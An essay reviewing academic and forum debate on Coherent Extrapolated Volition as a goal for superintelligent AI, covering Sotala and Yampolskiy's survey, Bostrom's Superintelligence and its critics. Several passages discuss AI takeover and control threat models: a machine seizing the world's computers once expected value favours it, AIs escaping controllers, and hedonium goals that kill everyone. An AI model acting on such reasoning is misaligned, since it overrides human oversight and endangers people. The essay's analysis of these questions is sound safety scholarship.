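The survey is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that perform at or above the human level in many domains, including new ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals into three groups. Societal proposals range from doing nothing to banning the technology, and include regulating research and enhancing human abilities. External constraints limit what an AGI can do, for example by sealing it in a virtual world. Internal constraints, which include CEV, concern the AGI's own goals and design. After most types of proposal, they added a short passage headed "our view", which makes it fairly easy to separate their opinions from the ones they report.

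They expected external constraints to buy time with weaker machines but to fail against a superintelligence, so in the long run safety would depend on internal design. They also held that a proposal needs a way to make nearly all AGIs safe or to prevent the rest from doing much harm, because even one dangerous AGI could do serious damage. Many proposals don't meet this condition.

In a footnote, Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguished machine ethics from what they called "AGI ethics", a separate community that studied much more advanced machines. They left out machine ethics papers that seemed too narrow for their purposes. Their survey therefore discussed CEV in an academic journal but did little to bring it to the attention of the people who had built programs like MedEthEx.

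"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" borrows machine ethics' main distinction, between top-down and bottom-up approaches, and classes CEV as top-down. The label fits badly because CEV's designers specify only the conditions of reflection, and the values come from that reflection.

#### From learning values to extrapolating them

Sotala and Yampolskiy placed CEV under "value learning", within the top-down group, and described simpler designs first. Tim Freeman had described an algorithm that watches people, infers a utility function from what they do and tries to satisfy everyone's preferences. Daniel Dewey had proposed machines that start with many possible utility functions, each with a probability, and look for the ones that best match human preferences.

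Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that people have utility functions, because desires change over time and lack the consistency that a utility function requires. Nielsen and Jensen treated the inconsistencies as random errors, but Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that this misdescribes people, whose choices come from several competing systems, only some of which resemble utility functions. They were less hopeful than Muehlhauser and Helm, who had suggested that habit might hide a consistent utility function. Even a perfect record of an addict's desire for a drug would leave out the addict's wish not to want it.

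That last point leads to ideal preference theories, and then to CEV. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited Sobel's 1994 paper as a source for these theories, but didn't mention that Sobel wrote it to show that the theories are unworkable. A reader who knew only the survey could easily take Sobel for a supporter. The survey also didn't cite Muehlhauser and crazy88's reply to Sobel, which MIRI published the same year.

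### Five features of CEV

Sotala and Yampolskiy quoted Yudkowsky's definition and then listed five desirable features that Tarleton had found in CEV in 2010:

- The machine gets most of its goals from human minds while it is running, and its programmers write in only a few.
- It finds out the facts, and corrects wishes that rest on false beliefs.
- It is a singleton, the only superintelligent AGI, and it takes control of the world with whatever goals the process produces.
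- People's preferences go through a stage of reflection and revision.
- The machine combines the preferences of the whole group "somehow".

Tarleton thought many different algorithms could have these features. On this view, CEV is a family of designs, and an objection to one version may not apply to the others.

Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition doesn't include a singleton, and a machine could extrapolate people's wishes and merely report the result. But a singleton does meet Sotala and Yampolskiy's condition about other people's machines, since it could stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. However, nobody could stop the singleton if its extrapolation were wrong. Goertzel and Pitt preferred a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that would police one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that such a community can restrain one rogue machine but doesn't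 help if most of its members share the same flaw.

The last feature is a placeholder, and Sotala and Yampolskiy did little to specify it. They described Goertzel's two alternatives to CEV but did not discuss Arrow's theorem or how to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

They also mentioned Paul Christiano's 2012 attempt to make extrapolation precise. He had sketched a formal procedure, which he called "indirect normativity", for approximating the values a group of people would settle on with unlimited time and resources to consider them.

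### Difficulties, and whose they are

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that CEV "remains vaguely defined" and cited five works that criticise it. Two are Goertzel's 2010 post and his article with Pitt. The others are a 2005 critique by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, the economist James Miller's book *Singularity Rising* (2012) and a 2011 paper by Mark Waser, who wanted AGIs to form their own goals as long as they let others pursue theirs. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported Goertzel's fear of ending up far from present values, but added that it is unclear whether this would be bad. They didn't say what Hibbard, Miller or Waser objected to in CEV.

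Hibbard (2005) raised objections worth reporting in *SIAI CV critique*. He thought that people's extrapolated wishes would probably fail to converge, and that the theory would then have "no real impact on the future". Non-convergence is also one of the two main problems that the LessWrong Wiki lists for CEV, yet Sotala and Yampolskiy never raised it in their discussion. The omission is strange because they quote Yudkowsky's clause about acting only where the extrapolation converges.

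Hibbard also complained that the institute relied on a mature superintelligence to discover humanity's volition but didn't say what values would guide the machine while it developed. The institute held that it didn't need such values because it would build a "really powerful optimization process" and not a sentient mind. Hibbard doubted that anyone could build such a process without something like reinforcement learning, whose rewards already contain values.

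#### The authors' own objections

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave no source for their other difficulties with extrapolation, so these are probably their own, though some had been made before.

They thought the process would be very hard to specify exactly, because it requires a program that defines human values formally and rigorously. Yudkowsky agreed, and had called the task "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for anyone using ordinary programming skills.

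They also worried about computation. On one reading of CEV, the machine has to model the values of everyone on Earth, and then how those values would develop as people talked to one another, grew more intelligent and chose which values to keep. Some rough arithmetic, which is not in the survey, gives an idea of the scale. Among n people there are

n(n − 1) / 2

possible pairs, so 7 billion people make about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs who might influence each other. A machine wouldn't need to simulate every pair, since most people never meet and opinions spread in fairly regular ways. But each shortcut is a guess about which influences matter, and the clause about having "grown up farther together" makes those influences part of the answer.

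Sotala and Yampolskiy's best objection is that the machine would have to behave safely from the start, before it had finished the calculation. Even if it could eventually obtain enough computing power, it might do vast damage "before understanding what it was doing wrong". They also repeated Omohundro's argument that extra resources help with almost any goal. Together these points imply that a machine whose first task is to work out what humanity wants has a motive to seize the world's computers. People would object, but the machine would not yet know how much weight to give their objection. Yudkowsky's instruction to call a programmer when an extrapolation becomes too uncertain doesn't obviously cover this case, because the machine may be quite certain that it needs more computers. Hibbard had pointed to the same problem nine years earlier when he asked about the values of a growing machine.

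Finally, Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that there may be several valid ways to define extrapolation, "with no objective grounds for choosing one rather than another". Goertzel and Pitt had made nearly the same complaint. This objection is more damaging than the one about computation, because faster computers won't resolve it. For example, humanity might keep eating meat if people reflected alone but stop if they reflected together, so designers who chose between these procedures would also be choosing the result.

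The survey's discussion of enhancing humans contains one idea that might help. An AGI could extrapolate an upload's goals directly from its brain, and the upload could comment on the results. That would give researchers some of the testing that Allen had asked for, at least for short extrapolations. But it would require uploads, and Sotala and Yampolskiy weren't sure that these would arrive before AGI.

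### The verdict beside rival designs

Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless ranked value learning first among internal designs for the long term. Their opinions of the main candidates were as follows.

| Design | How it is supposed to work | Sotala and Yampolskiy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning, including CEV | The machine works out what people value, or would value on reflection | Most reliable "if it could be made to work", but perhaps intractable or impossible to formalise |
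| Human-like architecture | The machine copies mechanisms of the human brain and learns morality as people do | Less safe, possibly easier to build, and likely to lose out to more efficient designs |
| Evolutionary invariants | Designers rely on traits, such as honesty, that survive competition between AGIs | Unworkable, and might not even keep humanity alive |
| Reinforcement learning | Trainers reward ethical behaviour | Unworkable once the machine can change its surroundings against its controllers' will |
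| AGI Nanny | A moderately superhuman machine holds off more dangerous ones for a time | Some promise, but its goals may be no easier to define |
| Oracle AI | The machine only answers questions | A useful stepping stone that owners will be tempted to set free |

They added that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, would be important for any design.

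Sotala and Yampolskiy rated CEV highly mostly because of how it handled the complexity of human values. They accepted the argument that these values are complex and that leaving out even one could ruin the future. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine that has every human value except novelty creates much the same looping minds as Muehlhauser and Helm's hedonistic superoptimizer. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought value learning was the only top-down approach that properly accounted for this complexity, since its criterion is whether humanity would have endorsed an action "if it had known the consequences".

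That question describes extrapolation but not Freeman's algorithm, which infers what people want from what they do. In their conclusion, Sotala and Yampolskiy used "value learning" and "value extrapolation" interchangeably. So they recommended the family of proposals that includes CEV, but it is hard to tell whether they would have picked CEV over a simpler member of that family.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's stated aim was also more modest than CEV's. By "human values" they meant basic values that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering, preserving humanity and not forcibly reprogramming people's brains. A designer who wanted only these might ask why the machine needs to predict centuries of moral growth. Sotala and Yampolskiy could answer, as Yudkowsky did about ten commandments, that a short list leaves too much out. That answer depends on the complexity argument being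 right, and they took that argument largely from Yudkowsky and from Muehlhauser and Helm.

Their comparison of CEV with Goertzel and Pitt's blended volition is more even-handed. They thought blended volition more likely to avoid the problem of computation, because real people would work out much of what they want themselves, but this takes time. In a "hard takeoff", which they defined as an AGI taking effective control of the world within a few years or less, the machine would be in charge before people had finished teaching it. They also noted that a scheme requiring complete consensus gives everyone a veto. CEV suits a fast takeoff better, provided its designers have solved its problems beforehand.

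### Slepnev's two questions

Forum writers had raised different objections. Vladimir Slepnev's first question in *Two questions about CEV that worry me* (2010) was about moral progress. Supporters of CEV had said that extrapolating Archimedes should give much the same result as extrapolating a modern American. Slepnev thought this assumed that values have mostly improved over the centuries rather than merely drifted. Modern values are bound to look like progress to modern people.

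One commenter answered that people use many of the same methods to decide what is right as to decide what is true, and that those methods have clearly improved. On this view, people should drop a value if it exists only through historical accident and any society without it would reject it. Another replied that people don't behave this way. Many believers know they would worship a different god if they had been swapped at birth, but they don't worship their own any less.

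Someone else pointed to the growing number of people whose interests count. In reply, a commenter suspected the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, in which a man fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Values are so complicated, the commenter argued, that one could find a simple description for almost any direction of drift, and the people living at the end of it would think that description was a fine principle.

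This is a strong reply to anyone who uses history as evidence for CEV. It is less damaging to CEV itself because, as another commenter noticed, Archimedes and the American might be equally far from a shared result, or Archimedes might be closer. CEV needs their extrapolations to converge, which could happen even if history has made no overall progress toward that result. But without the evidence from history, there is little reason to think they would converge. One reader also wondered why the starting point mattered if Archimedes, a brain-damaged murderer and a chimpanzee would all reach the same result.

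Slepnev's second question was why anyone would build an AI to fulfil any volition but their own. If Yudkowsky wants what is best for humanity, an AI that extrapolates only his volition will discover this and act on it, and if he doesn't want that, why would he build CEV?

Yudkowsky replied that he was unsure what to say to people who asked this, besides "Don't be evil". Slepnev reasonably thought this did not answer the question, since a wish not to be evil would already be part of Yudkowsky's volition. Other readers offered practical reasons. A programmer's volition contains more than good will, and the programmer might have a stroke shortly before the machine reads it. A programmer also needs money and allies, and people are more likely to support a machine that serves everybody. A sceptic answered that ten backers and Yudkowsky could instead agree to take an eleventh of the universe each.

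The most useful answer came from someone who pointed out that a promise to serve humanity is worth little unless outsiders can inspect the research. That is a reason to write humanity into the program explicitly. Outsiders could check code that extrapolates everyone, but if the machine extrapolated Yudkowsky instead, they would have to trust that he was benevolent.

#### Watermelons

A reader of Slepnev's post raised a further objection, perhaps the best in the thread, by asking how anyone could tell humanity's volition from the result of a bug. In the reader's example, the machine announces that everyone will walk around with watermelons on their feet, because humans would want this if they had enough time to think together about footwear. The reader asked for some property that only a correct extrapolation would have, and nobody in the discussion supplied a test for such a property.

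Formal verification could prove that the code follows its designers' definition of extrapolation, but not that the definition is a good one. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited cryptography as a warning. Attackers have broken protocols that mathematicians had proved secure, because the proofs rested on assumptions that were false in practice.

### What reached print

Most of the practical objections from the forums reached the survey. Slepnev's readers had asked how anyone would calculate even one person's volition, and one said that leaving the job to the AI was "just moving the hard bit". Another said that the AI must know, before it becomes superintelligent, how to observe and calculate without breaking everything else. Sotala and Yampolskiy included versions of both points. They also covered part of the watermelon problem, writing that there is no objective way to choose between definitions of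 extrapolation, but they did not ask how people would recognise a faulty result.

The survey's discussion of CEV includes neither of Slepnev's own questions. The first was whether extrapolation would track moral progress or drift. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that past generations had very different values and that future ones probably will too, but they drew no conclusion about which it would track. Muehlhauser and Helm had listed moral progress as an advantage of extrapolation without considering that it might be drift. They had also asked whose values should count, which is close to Slepnev's second question.

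Dai's story about a villain who copies himself and an objection by Alexander Kruel, another LessWrong writer, are also missing. In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Kruel asked whether people would be extrapolating their volition or following their extrapolations. For instance, someone who already knew a subject would not want to learn it. A commenter replied that the machine would not ask the improved person "What do you want now?" This is the philosophers' point about the ideal adviser and the library card. It answers the example but not Kruel's larger worry that people who live by a forecast of their own growth may never actually grow.

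Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted informal sources. They cited several LessWrong posts and the blogs of Goertzel and Christiano, and they thanked Dai and the users of LessWrong for comments. Most of what they left out was moral philosophy: whose volition a programmer should serve, whether wiser people would agree, and why their wishes should bind anyone. These questions were easier to omit from a survey of engineering proposals than from a book about what a superintelligence ought to want.

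## Bostrom's chapter in Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) separated the question of which goal a superintelligence should have from the engineering question of how to give it one. In chapter 12 he surveyed ways of loading a goal into a machine. In chapter 13, "Choosing the criteria for choosing", he assumed that engineers could load any goal and asked which one they should choose. CEV was the first answer he considered, and he gave it more space than any other.

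Bostrom was a professor of philosophy at Oxford, and Oxford University Press published the book, so CEV gained an academic standing that the institute's own reports could not give it. But Bostrom already knew people at the institute. He thanked Yudkowsky for discussions, and Muehlhauser and Shulman for especially detailed comments.

### Why not write the values down?

Bostrom urged caution mainly because people have been badly wrong about ethics in the past. In medieval Europe, watching a political prisoner die under torture was respectable entertainment. Cat-burning was popular in sixteenth-century Paris, and 150 years before the book appeared, the law of the American South still supported slavery. Bostrom thought it very likely that people today also hold some gravely mistaken moral beliefs, and anyone who built those beliefs into a superintelligence might make them permanent. He wrote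 only that people "like to think of" many past changes as progress, which is compatible with Slepnev's suspicion that values merely drift. But a designer who can't tell progress from drift also has no good reason to fix the values of one particular year.

Philosophers don't agree on which ethical theory is correct. In a survey that Bostrom cited, 25.9 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Consequentialism had the support of 23.6 per cent, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, had 18.2 per cent. Since no theory had majority support, Bostrom inferred that most philosophers must be wrong.

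Even knowing the right theory would not be enough because, as Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton had argued in 2009, simple theories leave many details open. For hedonism alone, Bostrom listed eight questions, including whether two exact copies of a pleasant brain state count twice, whether pleasures can be subconscious, and how to treat tiny chances of enormous pleasure. He thought a wrong answer to any of them could be catastrophic. If a designer had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each one right (a figure not in the book), the chance of getting all eight right would be 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent.

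Bostrom's alternative was indirect normativity, in which designers state a condition that the right values must satisfy and the machine looks for values that satisfy it. Tarleton had recommended much the same thing, a meta-level approach, in 2010. Bostrom based indirect normativity on a "principle of epistemic deference". A superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more accurate than people's on most topics, so people should defer to its opinion whenever they can. He allowed for exceptions, such as a person's current thoughts if the machine can't scan the person's brain. The condition itself is a more important exception, because designers have to choose it before a superintelligence exists to advise them.

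### Acting before the answer is in

Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that a machine might do vast damage before it had worked out what humanity wants. Bostrom answered that it can act on estimates from the start. He imagined someone writing down a set of values, sealing them in an envelope and giving a machine the goal of realising them. The machine doesn't know what the values are, but it can guess that they are more likely to include reducing injustice than covering every lake with plastic bags. It has reason to learn more, and to avoid turning the planet into computers in the meantime, since that might destroy what it is supposed to protect.

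Bostrom gave a formula for such a machine. In slightly simplified notation, the machine picks the action y with the highest value of

Σ P(w | E, y) × [ Σ U(w) × P(U | w) ].

The outer sum covers every possible world (w), weighted by its probability given the evidence (E) and the action. The inner sum covers every candidate utility function (U), weighted by the probability that the envelope describes it. For CEV, humanity's extrapolated volition replaces the envelope.

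Suppose a machine is considering seizing the world's computers to speed up its research. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's volition would condemn this, which scores −100, and a 20 per cent chance that it would welcome it, which scores 50. The expected value is −80 + 10 = −70, so the machine does better to leave the computers alone, which scores 0. But if the second hypothesis gave the seizure a score of 500, the expected value would be 20 and the machine would go ahead. The machine therefore needs sensible initial probabilities and a common scale for rival hypotheses. Such a scale is hard to find for the same reasons that a common scale for different people is.

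Bostrom argued that people can already guess some of what humanity's extrapolated volition would favour. For example, it is more likely to favour rich and happy lives than to have everyone sit on stools in a dark room, in pain. A machine could use such estimates while it studied people, and would avoid running simulations full of suffering if it expected humanity to condemn them. Bostrom's example shows only that people can guess the easy cases. The philosopher Michael Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, agreed that such guesses are possible but wanted far more precision when so much is at stake. He added that nobody has an example of an extrapolated volition for a machine to learn from.

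### The definition, clause by clause

Bostrom's explanations of the clauses mostly follow Yudkowsky's. Like Yudkowsky, he took "thought faster" to include thinking better, and "grown up farther together" to mean learning and improving oneself in suitable company.

Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom distinguished convergence from coherence, the agreement between people. On his reading, the extrapolation converges where the machine can predict the result with fairly high confidence. The machine might be unable to tell what kind of cities people would want but be confident that they would not want constant agony or a universe full of paperclips. It should then prevent those outcomes and leave the cities alone. In a note, Bostrom added that it should presumably do so with as light a touch as possible.

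Bostrom took the last clauses, about extrapolating and interpreting as people wish, to mean that people have some say in the procedure. For example, an alcoholic may wish the extrapolation to ignore their craving for alcohol.

In his list, Bostrom does not explain "knew more" or "more the people we wished we were", though he later conceded that both ideas are hard to explain. Most of Sobel's objections concern what happens to a person who knows more. In his notes to the chapter, Bostrom cites Lewis and Railton, who held views like those behind CEV, but he does not cite Sobel or Rosati. He would probably have defended CEV much as Muehlhauser and crazy88 did, because he too thought that it could approximate whatever has value without being a moral theory.

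#### Mixing everyone's favourite dish

Bostrom credited the philosopher Rebecca Roache with the objection that blending the world's moral codes might produce something nobody wants, just as mixing the best flavours from everyone's favourite dishes would not make a good meal. He replied that CEV does not blend moral codes. People with different favourite dishes can still agree that food should not be poisonous, and the machine could prevent poisoning without interfering in how people cook.

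This makes CEV less frightening but also less useful. Prinzing expected people's extrapolated volitions to agree on food, shelter and company, but not on politics, economics or morality, so he thought the machine would be unable to act in those areas. He doubted that a neo-Nazi's extrapolated volition would include much goodwill towards a campaigner for social justice. A machine that only prevented wars and plagues would still be worth having, if people agreed to that much.

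In *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014), Häggström, the mathematician whose event led to Sotala and Yampolskiy's journal publication, worried that human values might be incoherent even without disagreement between people. He imagined a future in which everyone lies in bed with electrodes supplying constant pleasure. Nearly everyone would reject it because there would be nothing to strive for. So people want a future, F1, in which something is missing. F2, the same future with the missing thing supplied, must be better than F1, or the thing would not have been worth striving for. By the same reasoning, F3 is better than F2, and so on, perhaps until everyone is back in bed with the electrodes. If so, no future a superintelligence could offer would be good enough.

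A reader replied in Swedish that the good may lie in the whole sequence of choosing a goal, meeting obstacles and overcoming them. A climber who wants to reach a summit does not think arriving by helicopter would be just as good. If so, F2 is not better than F1 when someone hands over the missing thing, and the argument fails at its first step. Häggström admitted that this contradiction might be avoidable, but thought that human values might contain others. In that case CEV would at least fail quietly, since Yudkowsky had already allowed for the possibility that humanity wants nothing coherent.

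### Four reasons, and a truce

Bostrom counted seven arguments in the 2004 essay. He thought three of them made the same point, that any explicit list of rules is likely to have unintended consequences. The other four were that CEV leaves room for moral growth, keeps the programmers from seizing humanity's future, gives people less reason to fight over the machine's goal, and leaves humanity in charge.

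The argument about growth follows from what Bostrom said about past errors. On seizing the future, he pointed out that programmers about to create a superintelligence cannot avoid responsibility for the future, since even abandoning the project would affect the whole world. CEV would let them share their influence with everyone.

Yudkowsky had used the example of al-Qaeda programmers to argue for including the whole world. Bostrom imagined a debate between a member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would be happy with a compromise, such as educating girls only up to ninth grade. But both might accept CEV, because each can hope to win completely under it. The Taliban member believes that people would come to share his faith if they were less prejudiced and spent more time studying scripture, and the Humanist believes that clear thinking leads to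 humanism.

They can't both be right, so the truce depends on at least one of them being wrong about what reflection would do, and on both of them trusting reflection. Bostrom admitted in a note that some religious groups put faith above even ideal reasoning and might not consider CEV the best guide. They might still prefer it to the alternatives.

Bostrom took the last argument, about leaving humanity in charge, from the idea of an initial dynamic. People might resent a perfectly benevolent machine that managed every detail of their lives, and might prefer to make their own mistakes with a safety net. CEV could replace itself with a paternalistic machine, a democratic world government, or a system that gives everyone resources and prevents theft and assault "much like a law of nature". If people would want the machine to do nothing, it should shut itself down. This leaves humanity in charge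 only through its extrapolated wishes, so people who disliked the outcome could not necessarily vote it out.

### What CEV leaves open

Bostrom called CEV "the merest schematic" because designers could set several of its parameters in different ways. These include how much agreement is required before the machine acts, how easily a majority can overrule a minority, and what sort of society the extrapolated people grow up in.

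Bostrom gave the most space to the extrapolation base. The doubtful cases include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, future generations, animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials. He also asked whether each hemisphere of a split-brain patient should have its own weight, and whether that weight should equal a whole normal brain's. One option, similar to Yudkowsky's proposal, is to start with the adults then alive. Bostrom thought that borderline cases, such as fetuses, might not affect the result much because there are relatively few of them. This reasoning does not apply to animals, which greatly outnumber people.

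Anyone left out depends on the generosity of those included. The requirement of broad agreement makes this worse, because a minority can block help for outsiders. Suppose the machine needs 90 per cent agreement, and 85 per cent of extrapolated humanity wants to protect farm animals. The machine will do nothing, and Bostrom thought this result could be "morally rotten". Yudkowsky's lower threshold for preventing things may not help, because closing factory farms both prevents suffering and imposes a diet on everyone. The result would depend on how the program describes the choice. Bostrom suggested in a note that people who care about animals might bargain for their protection later by giving up some of their own resources, if the machine's ground rules allow it.

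#### Reasons to grab a larger share

People also have a reason to fight over the extrapolation base, since any group can increase its share of the future by keeping others out of it. Bostrom considered three excuses a group might give for doing this.

A sponsor might claim to own whatever it paid for. Bostrom answered that a project to build the first superintelligence imposes a vast risk on everyone, and that the only adequate compensation is a share of the benefits. Someone else might want to exclude people with evil preferences. Bostrom did not dismiss this worry and thought it hard to know how much good and bad there is in the average person, but he suspected that the people quickest to exclude others or seize power tend to be worse than average. Others might fight because they think a rival's version of CEV will not work. Bostrom said only that it would be better to settle such disagreements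 by a method more reliable than war.

Bostrom thought everyone might accept equal shares because equality is a natural place to stop arguing. Later in the chapter, he discussed "incentive wrapping", which would give contributors to a successful project extra resources or extra weight in the extrapolation. He wanted any reward to be modest, and compared a large one to a charity that spends 90 per cent of its income on advertising and bonuses for fundraisers. But even a modest reward of extra weight would restart the argument about who deserves more. A reward may also be unnecessary because, as Bostrom noted, humanity's extrapolated volition might choose to reward the contributors anyway.

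### Moral rightness

Bostrom noted that extrapolated people might still be bad. He compared moral goodness to a precious metal and wondered whether refining human nature would yield "shining virtue, indifferent slag, or toxic sludge". He therefore considered telling the machine to do what is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. This goal, which he called moral rightness, needs no extrapolation base and no rule about how many people must agree.

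It does need moral truths to exist. If the machine judged it sufficiently probable that no suitable truths exist independently of anyone's point of view, it would fall back on CEV or shut itself down. The absence of such truths is more than a remote possibility. In the survey of philosophers, 56.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 27.7 per cent rejected or leaned against it.

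Philosophers have argued about the meaning of "morally right" since antiquity, and a wrong definition could have terrible results. Bostrom answered that the terms in CEV are hard to define too. A machine that understood language as well as an adult might learn what both sets of terms mean, then improve its understanding as it grew more intelligent. Prinzing was pessimistic about this because he thought that a machine could learn moral concepts only from how people talk about morality, and people disagree about nearly everything in it, including what makes an action right. The machine would then learn the human failings that using moral rightness is supposed to avoid.

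The machine would also have to act while unsure which moral theory is true. Bostrom warned that it should not always follow the most likely theory, or even take the action most likely to be right. An action with a 60 per cent chance of being slightly better than the alternative and a 40 per cent chance of being monstrous would be a poor choice. The machine would have to consider both how likely an action is to be wrong and how serious the wrong would be, and Bostrom offered only some early ideas about how to do that.

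Bostrom also noted that building such a machine might itself be wrong, perhaps because it would be arrogant to build one when many people disapprove. He proposed telling the machine to shut itself down if its creators had acted wrongly in making it.

### Moral permissibility

Under Bostrom's second alternative, moral permissibility, the machine rules out every morally impermissible action and then takes whichever remaining action humanity's CEV would prefer. It shuts down if part of the instruction has no clear meaning, if people are radically confused about the meaning, if moral realism is false, or if its creators acted impermissibly in building it.

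Bostrom meant permissibility in an objective sense. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing the patient is allergic to it has not done wrong in the ordinary sense, but the prescription was still objectively wrong. Likewise, programmers with the best intentions could build a machine that shuts itself down because it detects something they missed.

The moral permissibility proposal has a stricter fallback than moral rightness, which may revert to CEV. If there were no moral truths, a machine following moral permissibility would shut itself down even if it had determined exactly what humanity wanted.

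How much freedom people keep depends on which morality is true. If morality consists of a few prohibitions, such as those against killing or enslaving anyone, it leaves a wide choice of futures, but it may leave none if it always requires the best possible action.

### If hedonism were true

Muehlhauser and Helm had used a universe of tiny blissful minds as evidence against hedonism. Bostrom asked what each morality-based goal would lead to if hedonism were true and the machine knew it. He used a demanding version in which an action is right, or even permissible, only if no available action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The best action might be to turn all the matter within reach into "hedonium", which produces pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains do not produce pleasure efficiently, so everyone would probably die.

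| Goal | What the machine does in this case | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rightness | Makes hedonium everywhere | CEV or shutdown if there are no suitable moral truths |
| Moral permissibility | Makes hedonium everywhere, since only the best action is permissible | Shutdown if moral realism is false, the instruction is unclear or building the machine was wrong |
| CEV | Does what people would want on reflection, which could be all hedonium, some or none | Leaves open what people disagree about, and shuts down if they would want that |

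The fallbacks for the first two goals don't help here, because they protect people only if there turns out to be no morality. In this case there is one, and it requires their deaths. Only CEV gives people a chance of survival, because it depends on what they would want. It might still produce hedonium if reflection turned nearly everyone into a hedonist.

Bostrom was inclined to prefer a compromise. The machine could keep the Milky Way for people and animals, who might live there in "wonderful civilizations" for billions of years, and turn the rest of the accessible universe into hedonium. That would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, so the outcome would fall short of the moral best by only about one part in a hundred billion. Neither of the morality-based goals would lead to this outcome, and CEV could do so only if extrapolated people were generous enough to give up nearly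 everything.

#### Is one galaxy too much to keep?

Bostrom conceded that this preference does not put morality first in every case, but called it "consistent with placing great weight on morality". Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagreed. He thought the hedonium elsewhere was irrelevant because the decision changes only what happens in the Milky Way. Keeping the galaxy might mean 10²⁴ beings who thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ who would be even happier. Häggström thought this choice would dwarf every other immoral act on Earth. He compared Bostrom's use of fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

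If hedonism is true, Häggström is right about how great the wrong is, because lost pleasure matters equally no matter how much pleasure remains elsewhere. But Bostrom was describing how much a person cares about morality, which also depends on what the person gives up. Someone who gives away a fortune but keeps one coin clearly cares about charity, even if the coin could have saved a life. Häggström admitted that he shared the preference for keeping the galaxy, and might even be persuaded by the argument from fractions.

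Diego Caleiro answered Häggström in Katja Grace's LessWrong reading group on the book. Caleiro thought it "profoundly uncaring/inhuman" to deny people one galaxy after they had filled the rest of the universe with good. He also argued that people might remain unsure about morality even after the machine had thought about it for a long time. Such uncertainty is a good reason to keep a galaxy in real life, but it changes the example, in which the machine knows that hedonism is true.

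The compromise works only with a morality that can be partly satisfied. Another member of the group pointed out that a way of life devoted to noble struggle might contain more suffering than happiness, which would be bad in any galaxy for someone who wants to minimise suffering. Häggström gave a harsher case in a footnote. If hedonism is true and every conscious life contains more suffering than pleasure, the best possible universe has no conscious beings. A small preserve for humanity would then contain all the suffering in the universe, so it could not be defended as only a tiny departure from what morality requires.

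### Davis and the admirable dead

In his review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom had made the problem much too hard. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the review the following year. Muehlhauser had given Davis feedback, and the institute discussed the review on its blog in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015).

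Davis argued that understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be a master manipulator, and Davis replied that a machine that seemed completely amoral would be bad at manipulating people, so a superintelligence would need to understand morality. He saw no great technical difficulty in then getting it to behave morally.

Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, had already questioned that step. He wrote in chapter 12 that "an AI could know exactly what we meant and yet be indifferent". He also wanted designers to give the machine the right motives before it could fully understand human concepts, but nobody knows how to give a machine a goal that depends on a concept it doesn't yet have.

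Davis proposed choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead and forbidding the machine to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine could read their biographies, and it couldn't manipulate their preferences because they were dead. He intended this only as a minimum standard, to keep the machine from exterminating or enslaving people. He admitted that it would require an AI with very powerful understanding, but said the same was true of Bostrom's solutions. He was largely right about Bostrom's solutions, since Bostrom had suggested that a machine might need an adult's grasp of language before it could learn the terms in CEV.

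The test is a modest kind of indirect normativity, although Davis presented it as a simpler alternative. The designers name the judges, and the machine works out what they would have thought about things they never saw. Unlike CEV, the test does not involve predicting how the judges' views would have changed with more knowledge, and it only forbids actions.

Davis did not want a machine to look for a better morality. He thought the search unnecessary, because existing morality already forbids extermination, and dangerous, because the machine might decide, like the king in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are odious vermin. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that "decides to consider the question for itself". This is a strong objection to the moral rightness proposal, and Bostrom's hedonium case supports it. It has less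 force against CEV, in which the machine works out what people would want, although Davis could still worry about wishes that people would form only after centuries of imagined growth.

His choice of 1700 also shows the drawback of holding a machine to the moral views of one period. A panel of admirable people from that time would have stopped a machine from exterminating humanity, but many of them accepted slavery, and most would probably have strongly disapproved of votes for women. A machine that had to respect their disapproval could not help with that reform. Davis would have accepted this limitation for the sake of safety, but Bostrom was trying to avoid it.

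Prinzing later offered another alternative, telling the machine to love all people equally, with the kind of love that friends and families have for one another.

### What Bostrom endorsed

Bostrom also considered leaving the choice of goal to the machine by telling it to do whatever its designers would have had most reason to ask it to do. If, as some philosophers think, people always have most reason to do what is morally best, this goal is equivalent to moral rightness, and a machine pursuing it might kill everyone. He then considered telling the machine to take "the nicest action". This works only if the machine understands "nice" as the programmers intended, so the real instruction is "Do What I Mean". When Bostrom tried to explain that instruction in terms of what people would choose with more time, intelligence and facts, he arrived back at something like CEV.

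Bostrom treated this as a sign that CEV captures what indirect normativity is for. It could equally be a sign that the proposals share an unsolved problem, which is how to specify the conditions that make a person's choice a reliable guide. In the reading group's *Superintelligence 24*, Katja Grace (2015) found the chapter a bit light on the larger questions, such as what people should do if there is an objective morality and they don't care about it. Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way suggests an answer, but he gave no general rule for how much to sacrifice.

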